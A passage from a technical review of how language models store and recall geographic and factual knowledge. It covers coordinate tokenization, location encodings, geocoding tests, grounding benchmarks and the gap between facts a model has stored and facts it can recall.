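Since the prompt didn't identify the neighborhood, the models' modest success probably came from general assumptions about kinds of neighborhoods rather than remembered facts about particular ones. To examine these assumptions, Abrar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, the language model that most often ranked first, whether each characteristic raised or lowered a measure. They compared its answers with a regression on the real data for 28 combinations of seven measures and four metropolitan areas.

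Gemma 3 treated a larger share of Black residents as reducing movement in all 25 combinations where its answers showed a clear direction. It treated a larger share of Asian residents as increasing movement in all 25 clear cases, although the regression found the opposite in 27 of the 28 combinations. It gave nearly every characteristic the same direction regardless of measure or city.

Part of this rigidity may come from the method. The prompt required the model to classify each characteristic as facilitating or restricting movement and then derive its answer mechanically. The regression also estimated each characteristic's effect with the others held constant, which the prompt didn't require of the model. But the prompt didn't require a characteristic's effect to have the same direction in every city. The profile brought out something stored in the weights, apparently a set of broad assumptions,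 some of them wrong.

### Context that contains the answer

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the prompt deliberately supplies the answer. For one location each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, software calculated the number of residents, the population density, and the shops and services within walking distance. It put these into a short brief, which the models were told to treat as their source of truth. Perez tested eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, five of them both with and without thinking. The tests used three questions per city, and each conversation was repeated ten times.

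Perez split the answers into claims and sorted them by source and correctness. A claim is *brief-true* if it follows from the brief, *brief-false* if it comes from misreading the brief, *recall* if it is correct outside knowledge, and *hallucination* if it is false or unsupported outside information. In the benchmark's example, the claim that a Paris location has 8,440 residents is brief-true. Calling the area the Marais is recall, because the name isn't in the brief.

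These labels cannot fully separate supplied information from revealed knowledge, because they show only whether a claim *could* have come from the brief. If a model already knows that central Paris is dense, and the brief gives a high density, the answer "dense" is still labeled as coming from the brief. A human annotator and Claude Fable 5.1, the language model that did most of the labeling, agreed on 85% of 2,203 claims. They disagreed most often over statements such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the human attributed to the brief and Claude to outside knowledge.

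The last question in each city contained a false claim that the brief contradicted. In Chicago, the user praised the easy access to supermarkets, but the brief listed none. Each model could score up to 30 points across the three cities for rejecting these claims and citing the brief. Gemma 4 12B scored 22.5 or 23, depending on whether it used thinking. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, scored 4. In eight of ten conversations, Llama 3.1 8B correctly said in its first two answers that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's claim that there were some.

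Most models did worst in Hanoi, where the false claim was that hardly anyone lived in the area. The brief gave a density of about 40,500 people per square kilometer, but it also included a general warning that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Many models treated this warning as a fact about the location. Across all models, the score was 14% of the maximum in Hanoi and 65% in Chicago.

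A wrong answer to a context-rich prompt is therefore ambiguous too. Some models reported the figures correctly and then stopped relying on them, so an error doesn't show that the prompt lacked the information or that the model misread it. The benchmark has only one location per city and no large models, so it provides little evidence of how often the strongest current models do this.

### Replacing the name with a placeholder

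Researchers can remove the name from the prompt instead of removing pretraining from the learner. This makes facts the model has stored under that name hard to reach, but keeps the rest of the context. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) used this control with New Zealand plant specimens in *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*.

Collectors often recorded where they found a plant relative to some named place, and many of these names are missing from modern maps. The researchers wanted to locate these places using several such notes and the coordinates of the plants. They measured accuracy on 365 places whose locations they already knew. GPT-5.1 might have already learned these locations, so the researchers replaced each name in the prompt with "Kolombo" and told the model not to use prior knowledge.

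For a place called Kauangaroa, the prompt contained three specimen notes with coordinates. The first specimen came from "Near Fordell at Kolombo", the second from 1 km east of Kolombo, and the third from a river catchment to its west. GPT-5.1 reasoned that Kolombo must lie between the second and third specimens, and chose a point close to the first. That point was 0.8 km from the true location.

Across all 365 places, GPT-5.1's median error was 1.80 km when the prompt asked it to explain its reasoning. A statistical method that scored possible locations by their fit to the stated directions and distances had a median error of 1.43 km. GPT-5.1 made fewer very large errors, and its mean error was 5.89 km, compared with 8.95 km for the statistical method. The statistical method used no knowledge of New Zealand's place names, so the notes alone contained enough information to locate most of the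 places. GPT-5.1 also used coordinates well here, perhaps because it only had to compare them with one another, not recognize where they were.

A model could in principle infer the name behind the placeholder, because the prompt still included "Fordell", "Whangaehu River" and the coordinates. Telling a model not to use prior knowledge also doesn't guarantee that it won't. Fernando and colleagues note that knowledge from old documents or maps could improve a model's estimates for places that really are missing from modern maps, but could also introduce unsupported assumptions.

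The researchers didn't report results for the same prompts with the real names. That comparison would have measured how much the names add:

contribution of the name = score(real name) − score(placeholder)

The study shows that context can be enough without knowledge of the name, but not how much that knowledge would have helped.

### Which controls separate the two explanations

The controls differ in what they rule out.

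| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging nearby labels | A score that comes only from nearby training places | Clues in the prompt and stored knowledge |
| Learner without pretraining | Patterns that the learner can find in the prompt and examples | Facts about places, general understanding and faster learning |
| No training examples | Patterns learned from labels | Clues in the prompt and stored knowledge |
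| Profile without a name | Most memory of the particular place | Clues in the profile and general assumptions |
| Labeling each claim by source | The brief as the source of claims that go beyond it | Claims that the brief and the model's memory both support |
| Placeholder for the name | Direct recall from that name | Recall through other names or coordinates |

The comparison with XGBoost, which has no pretraining, gives the best evidence that GeoLLM's prompt revealed knowledge the model already had, at least for population density with few examples. As a useful second test, researchers could replace every name in the 6th Avenue prompt with an invented one and keep the distances and directions. They would also have to remove the coordinates, or check that the model couldn't use them to recover the names. If GPT-3.5's score then fell from 0.73 to about the 0.32 that XGBoost reached without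 names, the names would account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's advantage over XGBoost.

Even then, a fall in the score would not prove that the model had recalled facts about particular places, because replacing "Theater District" also removes the ordinary meaning of the words. Researchers could keep that meaning by using invented names of the same type, such as a theater district in a made-up city. They could also change the model, though this is more expensive. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. These models can learn ordinary language without learning which facts belong to which name, so they would make a closer comparison for GPT-3.5 than XGBoost does. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to the input.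 It represents locations with a fixed formula that contains no geographic knowledge, so any pattern beyond simple proximity must come from the model or its training.

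## Why coordinates are a poor way to ask about a place

The models in GeoLLM had trouble identifying places from their coordinates, partly because of how models process numbers and partly because of what people write about places.

### How a model reads a coordinate

A program called a *tokenizer* cuts a prompt into tokens before the model processes it. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models treat every digit as a token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), 2718281.828459045 becomes 271, 828, 1, a point, 828, 459 and 045. By the same rule, 40.76208, the latitude of the building on 6th Avenue, becomes four tokens (40,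 a point, 762 and 08), while a digit-by-digit tokenizer cuts it into eight.

The model then looks up an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. The tokens 762 and 763 need not have similar embeddings. The model also has to infer from the preceding tokens that 08 means eight hundred-thousandths of a degree here, not eight degrees.

As a result, two coordinates can look alike to a model but be far apart on the ground, or look different but be close together. The table compares two pairs of latitudes, assuming the same longitude within each pair.

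| Latitudes | Three-digit tokens | Digits that differ | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.99999 and 40.00001 | 39, point, 999, 99 and 40, point, 000, 01 | All seven | About 2 m |
| 40.76208 and 48.76208 | 40, point, 762, 08 and 48, point, 762, 08 | One | About 890 km |

A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, but the length of a degree of longitude is about 111 km multiplied by the cosine of the latitude, which gives 111 km at the equator, 84 km in Manhattan and 56 km at 60° north. A model therefore has to use the latitude to convert a difference in longitude into a distance.

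Engineers can remove both problems before the numbers reach the model. *HF-SID* (2026), a system for recommending places in location-based apps, converts latitude and longitude into three coordinates in meters, measured from the center of the Earth. The straight-line distance between two points is 2R sin(d/2R), where R is the Earth's radius and d is the distance along the surface. Within a city, the two distances are almost identical. The system also adds the later digits to each digit as a decimal fraction. Going from 399 to 400 therefore moves the hundreds position from 3.99 to 4.00, whereas ordinary digits would all change at once.

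Tokenization is only part of the explanation. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, and it still scored 0.00 in GeoLLM when given only coordinates. In tests by Truong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 99.1% on calculating the distance between two points but named the right city for only 16.8% of coordinates, so it could evidently do arithmetic with coordinates even when it couldn't name the city.

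### What people write about places

Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometers, which contain roughly 60 million different pairs of coordinates at five decimal places. Hardly any of those pairs appear in a model's training text. The name "Manhattan" appears constantly, in news stories, novels, census summaries and apartment listings, and many of these mention how crowded it is. A model given the name can use what it learned from all of them.

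Coordinates in text often appear beside a place name. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) cites an analysis that found geographic data in about 19% of the documents in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. A prominent source was Google Maps links, which frequently include both coordinates and a place name. Such a link can teach a model what a point is called, but not how many people live there.

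In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the coordinates of about 48,000 towns and cities. Its errors tended to be smaller for names that its tokenizer split into fewer tokens relative to their length. Tokenizers give common strings of letters their own tokens, so the researchers suspect that these names, or parts of them, appeared more often in the training text and that the model knew more about the places, though they didn't test this directly.

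### Replacing the digits with a continuous encoding

If digits are a poor way to represent a location, a better representation should help. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests this using Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. A language model extracted short phrases about location from the listings, such as "Three blocks from the nearest beach", producing more than 220,000 pairs of locations and phrases for each city.

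They then fine-tuned three open models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, to write such phrases for a given location. They trained a separate version for each of five ways of giving the location:

- *Text*: the coordinates, to six decimal places.
- *Grid cell*: an arbitrary label for the cell containing the point. The cells were about 500 m across in Los Angeles and a little over 1 km in London.
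- *Geohash*: a nine-character code such as gcpugf00y. Nearby points usually share their first few characters.
- *Continuous encoding*: 144 numbers calculated from the coordinates by a fixed formula. A small trained component converts them into an embedding, which takes the place of the coordinate's tokens.
- *Hybrid*: the text followed by the continuous encoding.

The researchers withheld every listing in a random 20% of the grid cells. They used training locations to test what a model had memorized and the withheld cells to test whether it could generalize. Each model wrote four phrases per location, which the researchers compared with the hosts' own. The table shows the average BERTScore across the three models. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and identical phrases score 1.

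| How the prompt gave the location | Los Angeles, seen | London, seen | Los Angeles, unseen | London, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.559 | 0.578 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Grid cell | 0.539 | 0.559 | 0.491 | 0.518 |
| Geohash | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.554 | 0.573 | 0.547 | 0.561 |
| Hybrid | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.561 |
| No model: random training phrases | 0.441 | 0.466 | – | – |
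| No model: phrases from the four nearest training locations | – | – | 0.521 | 0.531 |

Text did best overall at seen locations, where a model can memorize which phrases go with an exact string of digits. In unseen areas, the continuous encoding scored higher than text for all three models in both cities. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, it scored higher in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen3.5 in Los Angeles, where text scored 0.324 and the continuous encoding 0.321.

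The gains are modest. Text beat copying phrases from the nearest training locations by 0.016 in Los Angeles and 0.026 in London. The continuous encoding beat copying by 0.026 in Los Angeles and 0.030 in London. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per encoding, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gains, but probably not all, because their direction was consistent. The advantage also grew with distance from the training locations. In the farthest 20% of test locations, the continuous encoding did best in five of the six combinations of model and city, and the hybrid did best in the other.

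The researchers also tested whether the phrases were useful by training a separate model to find locations from descriptions, with and without extra phrases written by the fine-tuned models. With phrases from the continuous encoding, the share of test locations that fell within the model's top 1% of the map rose by 0.63 percentage points. Phrases from text coordinates raised it by 0.20 points, which was not statistically significant.

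A smaller test shows the kind of error involved. The researchers asked versions of Gemma 4 how far seven places in withheld areas were from Los Angeles International Airport. For three places that were 1.3, 7.3 and 9.6 miles away, the version with text coordinates gave 15 miles each time, while the version with the continuous encoding gave 2.5, 10 and 20. However, the version with the continuous encoding came closest for only three of the seven places, so the test is more an illustration than a result.

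Models given coordinates as text still did better than copying from neighbors, so they had learned something general about how digits relate to places. They had about 180,000 training pairs in a single city, compared with at most 10,000 places spread over the world in GeoLLM.

### Why a low score from coordinates doesn't show missing knowledge

Chu and colleagues also tested the three models without fine-tuning, giving them coordinates as text. In Los Angeles, GPT-OSS scored 0.405, Qwen3.5 0.426 and Gemma 4 0.439, all below the 0.441 for random training phrases. In London, GPT-OSS scored 0.416 and Qwen3.5 0.456, both below the 0.466 for random phrases, while Gemma 4 scored 0.501. The researchers conclude that the pretrained models contain limited geographic knowledge about these cities, and that the fine-tuned models acquired theirs through fine-tuning.

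This doesn't follow, because the prompt identified the place only by its coordinates, without naming Los Angeles or London. It consisted of "You are at location", the coordinates, and a request for a detailed description using only the information in the coordinates. A model might know a great deal about Santa Monica and still fail to recognize it from 34.01 and −118.49.

The random baseline also had an advantage that had little to do with knowing locations. Its phrases came from real listings in the same city, so they had the right style and length and often mentioned popular features such as beaches or restaurants, while an untuned model had to guess what kind of description the researchers wanted.

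The label of a withheld grid cell gives the model almost no information about the place, because the labels are arbitrary and the model never saw that one in training. The models with grid cells still scored 0.491 in the unseen parts of Los Angeles, while the untuned models averaged 0.423 at seen locations. Learning the style and the general character of the city apparently accounted for this gain of about 0.07, which is half of the total improvement from 0.423 to the 0.559 reached with text after fine-tuning. The comparison is approximate because the test locations differ.

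A better test of the untuned models' knowledge would prompt them with the neighborhood's name and a few example phrases from another city. If their output still scored no better than random phrases, missing knowledge would be a more plausible explanation.

### Maps made one point at a time

The land-or-water maps from August 2025 are the best-known evidence that models can tell something about a place from coordinates alone. The experimenter sampled points across the globe, usually every 2 degrees, or about 220 km at the equator. For each point, the experimenter gave the model the latitude and longitude in a separate prompt and told it to answer only "Land" or "Water".

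Instead of recording only the model's answer, the experimenter took the log-probabilities of the two words, a for "Land" and b for "Water", and applied a *softmax*, which converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(land) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, P(land) is 0.75. Plotting this value for every point produces a map shaded by the model's confidence. Some companies don't provide log-probabilities, so for their models the experimenter usually asked each question four times and counted the answers.

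In the Qwen 2.5 series, the maps improved with model size. The model that put land everywhere was the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights. A model three times larger put more land in the northeast than in the southwest, as there is on Earth. At 7 billion weights, separate blobs appeared for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and the next larger model's map had a rough Africa and South America. That map also had a faint cross where the latitude and longitude were the same number, so the repeated digits seem to have affected the answers.

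The experimenter argues that the smooth blobs are evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized individual coordinates would show spots of land around cities. Truong and colleagues also found evidence against memorization when they randomly shifted coordinates by up to about 1 km, which barely changed how often models named the right country, province or city. But a 1 km shift usually changes only the second decimal place and beyond, so the result mainly shows that models rely on the leading digits, which are enough to distinguish Africa from the Atlantic but not neighboring parts of a city.

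Readers of the experiment objected that the maps still understate what the models know. A person who can draw a good world map from memory might not be able to say whether a given latitude and longitude is on land. That person could sketch the map and find the point on it, but the model had to answer each question immediately, without seeing its other answers. One reader had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to write code that drew individual countries and, comparing informally, thought the drawings showed far more geographic knowledge than the coordinate method did.

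Another reader tried what3words, a system that labels every 3-meter square on Earth with three arbitrary words. Even with web search, GPT-5 concluded that an address in Westminster, in central London, was probably at sea. Words are therefore no better than digits unless the training text connects them with facts. Coordinates have one advantage over such labels, because a model that knows two points are on land can guess that a point between them is too.

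Coordinates are useful when the question is about position. Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 22 questions about directions between cities, such as the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. Models tend to answer that Toronto is farther north because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is farther north. On the ten questions that invite this mistake, adding the cities' coordinates raised the number of correct answers from seven to ten. On all 22, GPT-4.1's score rose from 41% to 64%.

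### From names to coordinates and back

*Geocoding* converts a name to coordinates, the reverse of the lookup in GeoLLM. A model that can do one might seem able to do the other.

Early open models were poor at geocoding. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, asked several of them for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. When the prompt began "The geo-coordinates of", the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave usable answers for 89% of the cities, with a mean error of 864 km. With "The latitude and longitude of", the error fell to 386 km, but the model answered for only 31% of the cities. The error may have fallen because the model answered for the cities it could locate most accurately. The prompts also left out the country, so a model could give the correct coordinates of a different city with the same name.

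Newer models do better, but unevenly. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), tested 29 open models on the 1,000 largest municipalities in France. The best had a mean error of 87 km. Several Mistral and Llama models failed to write negative longitudes, which mirrored western France across the Greenwich meridian. A model that gets every digit of Brest's coordinates right but omits the minus sign puts this Atlantic port about 660 km too far east, in Champagne. Such a model might know where Brest is and make the error only when it writes the answer.

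For a well-known landmark, the error can be much smaller. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck, Austria. The typical error was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini. Gemini's answers clustered about 316 m too far north, so their consistency did not indicate accuracy. The researchers suspect that more prominent landmarks to the north influenced both models.

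A place's own name isn't always the best way to identify it. Masis and O'Connor asked models for a rectangle around each of 1,000 places from Wikipedia. The table shows the average distance in kilometers between the center of the model's rectangle and the place's true center.

| What the prompt gave | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place's name and country | 222 | 264 | 333 |
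| A description that mentions other places, without the name | 120 | 69 | 115 |
| The same description, with the coordinates of those other places | 83 | 92 | 36 |

Describing a place by its surroundings worked better than naming it, probably because many of the places were obscure and their surroundings were better known. The models had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in training, so they may have recognized some descriptions. Adding the coordinates of the other places helped two of the three models. This fits the New Zealand plant study, where GPT-5.1 also handled coordinates well once the prompt connected them with places.

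In the other direction, when models are given coordinates and asked to name the place, accuracy falls sharply as the area gets smaller. Abbasi and colleagues asked which Austrian state each of 840 points was in. GPT-4o was right for 81% and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%, but GPT-4o recognized only 47% of the points in the state of Salzburg. Both models' elevation estimates followed the general shape of the Alps but were often off by hundreds of meters. In the tests by Truong and colleagues, models named the right country 59–97% of the time and the right province 26–73% of the time. For the city, accuracy averaged 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia, presumably because the training text contains fewer coordinates for places there.

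These studies use different places and measures, so their results don't establish that geocoding is easier than its reverse. Truong and colleagues came closest to testing both. They gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, accepting answers within 0.1 degrees. The average score was 8.3%, hardly better than the 7.3% for naming a city from its coordinates. But some of the names were misleading. One question gave the name San Diego and a latitude of 10.3° north, which matches a city in Colombia, so a model that answered with the longitude of San Diego, California, would have failed.

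A name is a better way to ask about density than coordinates, because the model doesn't need to know the coordinates. Researchers can decode approximate latitudes and longitudes from a model's hidden states after it reads a place name, but models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which they learned it, so a model may find it harder to get from coordinates to a name. Even if both directions are equally hard, an error in identifying the place carries over to whatever the model says about it. When Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, a town in Nigeria, it named Akure, a state capital about 35 km away, so any density it then recalled would have been for Akure.

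## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that answers badly from coordinates may still know a lot about the place. Calderon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in many kinds of facts, most of them unrelated to maps. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and put them to 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. *Thinking* is text that a model generates before its final answer, either because its developer trained it to or because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

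### How the study separates storage from recall

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The table shows the ten questions for this fact.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context tasks | 2 | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question placed after the text. |
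| Direct questions | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again? |
| Reverse questions | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? |
| Multiple choice | 4 | The same direct and reverse questions, each with four possible answers |

The answer to a direct question is the name that comes second in the article, and the answer to a reverse question is the name that comes first. Each question has two versions, one close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.

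The context tasks show the model about 100 words of the Wikipedia article. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so this text roughly recreates the conditions in which a model learned the fact. The four plain questions (two direct and two reverse) give only enough detail to make the answer unique.

Another model marks the answers, and each question gets a grade:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

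Answers that are too general or don't address the question count as neither. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two context tasks, without thinking.
- A model *knows* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four plain questions.

A model *recalls* a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

Suppose a model gets an invented fact right in 7 of 8 attempts at a context task. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. On the four plain questions, it is right in 8, 6, 3 and 1 of 8 attempts, for grades of 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125. The last two grades are too low for the model to count as knowing the fact, so it encodes the fact but fails to recall it. A test with only one plain question would have counted the fact as known if it used the first question and as missing if it used the last.

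### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table gives the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
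| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). Most of these models' errors were therefore on facts they had stored.

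Calderon and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models encoded but couldn't recall without thinking rose from about 14% at 1 billion weights to 40% at 27 billion. But the larger models also stored more facts that they could fail to recall. From smallest to largest, the three Gemma models in the table recalled 6%, 24% and 47% of the facts they encoded without thinking. Recall therefore improved with size too, and recall failures became more prominent because storage failures fell so quickly.

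### How much the scoring rules contribute

Knowing a fact is harder than encoding it under these definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one question but has to pass four to count as knowing it. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without context, and with independent results would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are similar to the real results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even though the hypothetical model has no special difficulty with plain questions.

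Real results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails one wording of a question often fails the other. The scoring rules therefore probably explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests, but they could still explain a good part of it.

Leaving out the reverse questions gives a fairer comparison, because the direct questions have the same answers as the context tasks. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it failed on about 17%. When it also had to pass the reverse questions, it failed on about 35%, so about half of that gap depends on counting them. Even the 17% comes from an uneven comparison, because a fact counts as encoded if GPT-5 passes either context task, but it must pass both direct questions to count as recalled. The cleanest test would compare one direct question with the context task that asks the same question after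 the article text.

Calderon and colleagues checked several other choices they had made:

- Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to as much as 0.99 changed the percentages, but the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many of them.
- Three ways of handling unclear answers gave similar results.
- Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
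- With eight answers per question, the share of facts that a model passed was stable to within about half a percentage point.

These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from the cutoff, the grader or chance. They don't test the effect of the difference between "at least one" and "all", because every version of the analysis kept both rules. The evidence that recall failures exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for their exact number.

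### Whether the context lets a model guess

The article text might help a model work out an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model reject answers easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Their filters kept only 36% of the candidates. They also turned thinking off for the context tasks, to make it harder for a model to reason its way to the answer.

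Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts from the same text, so most answers can't be inferred from the text alone. But GPT-5 has far more related knowledge, so it might guess correctly where Gemma can't. In one acceptable example from a filter's instructions, the model must say that the refurbished Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A model that knew only that those games took place in Athens could probably infer this. The stricter cutoff reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but a model could make the same good inference eight times out of eight.

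Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall with a much smaller clue. They gave 16 open models trivia questions, then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the models continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the first token can also make guessing easier. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer.

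To measure this, they ran a control on four of the models, using questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the tokens so that the model had originally assigned them about the same probability. If the correct token only helped with guessing, a model should continue from both tokens with equal confidence on average. The models were more confident after the correct token 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests the models had some knowledge of the answers, but the difference is modest, so guesses may account for many of the other corrections.

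### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that language models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Models do worse on rare facts than on popular ones, and researchers have usually assumed that they fail to store the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

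The scoring rules could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, again with independent results and no benefit from context. It would be scored as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but as knowing 85% and 63%, so a small difference in difficulty would look like a large gap in recall. The high encoding rate still suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts, but comparing the gaps in encoding and knowledge doesn't show that rarity affects recall more than storage.

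Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted appearances directly, using the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is all public. On questions about names that appeared exactly once, the models answered correctly 54% of the time, while a classifier trained on their hidden states scored 84%. This gap suggests that one appearance can leave more information in a model than its answers show, although the two scores measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not a direct measure of failed recall. The gap narrowed in larger models.

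### Questions asked in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a fact in one order may be unable to produce it in the other. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, which the models couldn't have learned elsewhere. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first. Models that had seen a fact only with the name first were no more likely to produce the right name than a random word when given the description. Yet models can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it, so they understand what the reversed sentence means.

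*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to word order. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in each direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that even trillions of training tokens don't solve the problem because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. Their remedy is to train on each text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact.

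The effect was much weaker for the Wikipedia facts. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Real facts often appear in several texts, some of which probably state them in the opposite order, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order completely. This comparison uses the same rule for both directions, so the difference between "at least one" and "all" can't explain the gap. The gap also remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models didn't encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

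The gap largely disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the connection in both directions but can't always produce the answer in reverse.

Another explanation is that the answer options let a model use the direction in which it can already recall the fact. Given "Love and Money" as an option, the model can recall that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson and match him to the question, even if it cannot recall the band from his name. Some options are also easy to eliminate. For example, the reverse question about Paterson includes Friends Again as a wrong option, but the question itself says that his bandmates had left that group. On either explanation, the model has stored the fact but cannot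 recall it in one direction. The explanations differ on whether the weights contain a connection from Paterson to the band at all.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The rules were the same with and without thinking, so they can't have created these gains.

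In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored, although a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

Prompting a model to reason was less effective than training it to. When Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more weights were prompted to reason step by step, they were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be consistently correct. In the models trained to think, reasoning made both more likely.

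Further training can also improve what a model recalls without thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for the correct answers it occasionally produces, until it produces them reliably. This works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right already, which suggests the training makes stored facts easier to reach instead of adding new ones.

### Why a different query can make recall fail

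Calderon and colleagues propose that models recall a fact less well the more a question departs from the form in which they learned it, for example by leaving out the surrounding text or reversing the order. Rewording seems to matter less. In 104 statistical tests, the researchers found no significant difference between questions close to the article's wording and everyday versions. These tests could detect only a general advantage for one style, so a model might still answer one fact only in the formal wording and another only in the everyday one. Even so, the proposed effect probably depends more on which details the question contains, and in which order, than on its exact words.

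*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested how much a person's name helps models connect facts about them. Models were given a fact about an unnamed person from tennis, acting or technology, and asked which of several other facts was about the same person. They were also asked the same questions with the name included. For the less popular actors, removing the name lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from about 78% to 57%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 78% to 62%. Both models could think before answering.

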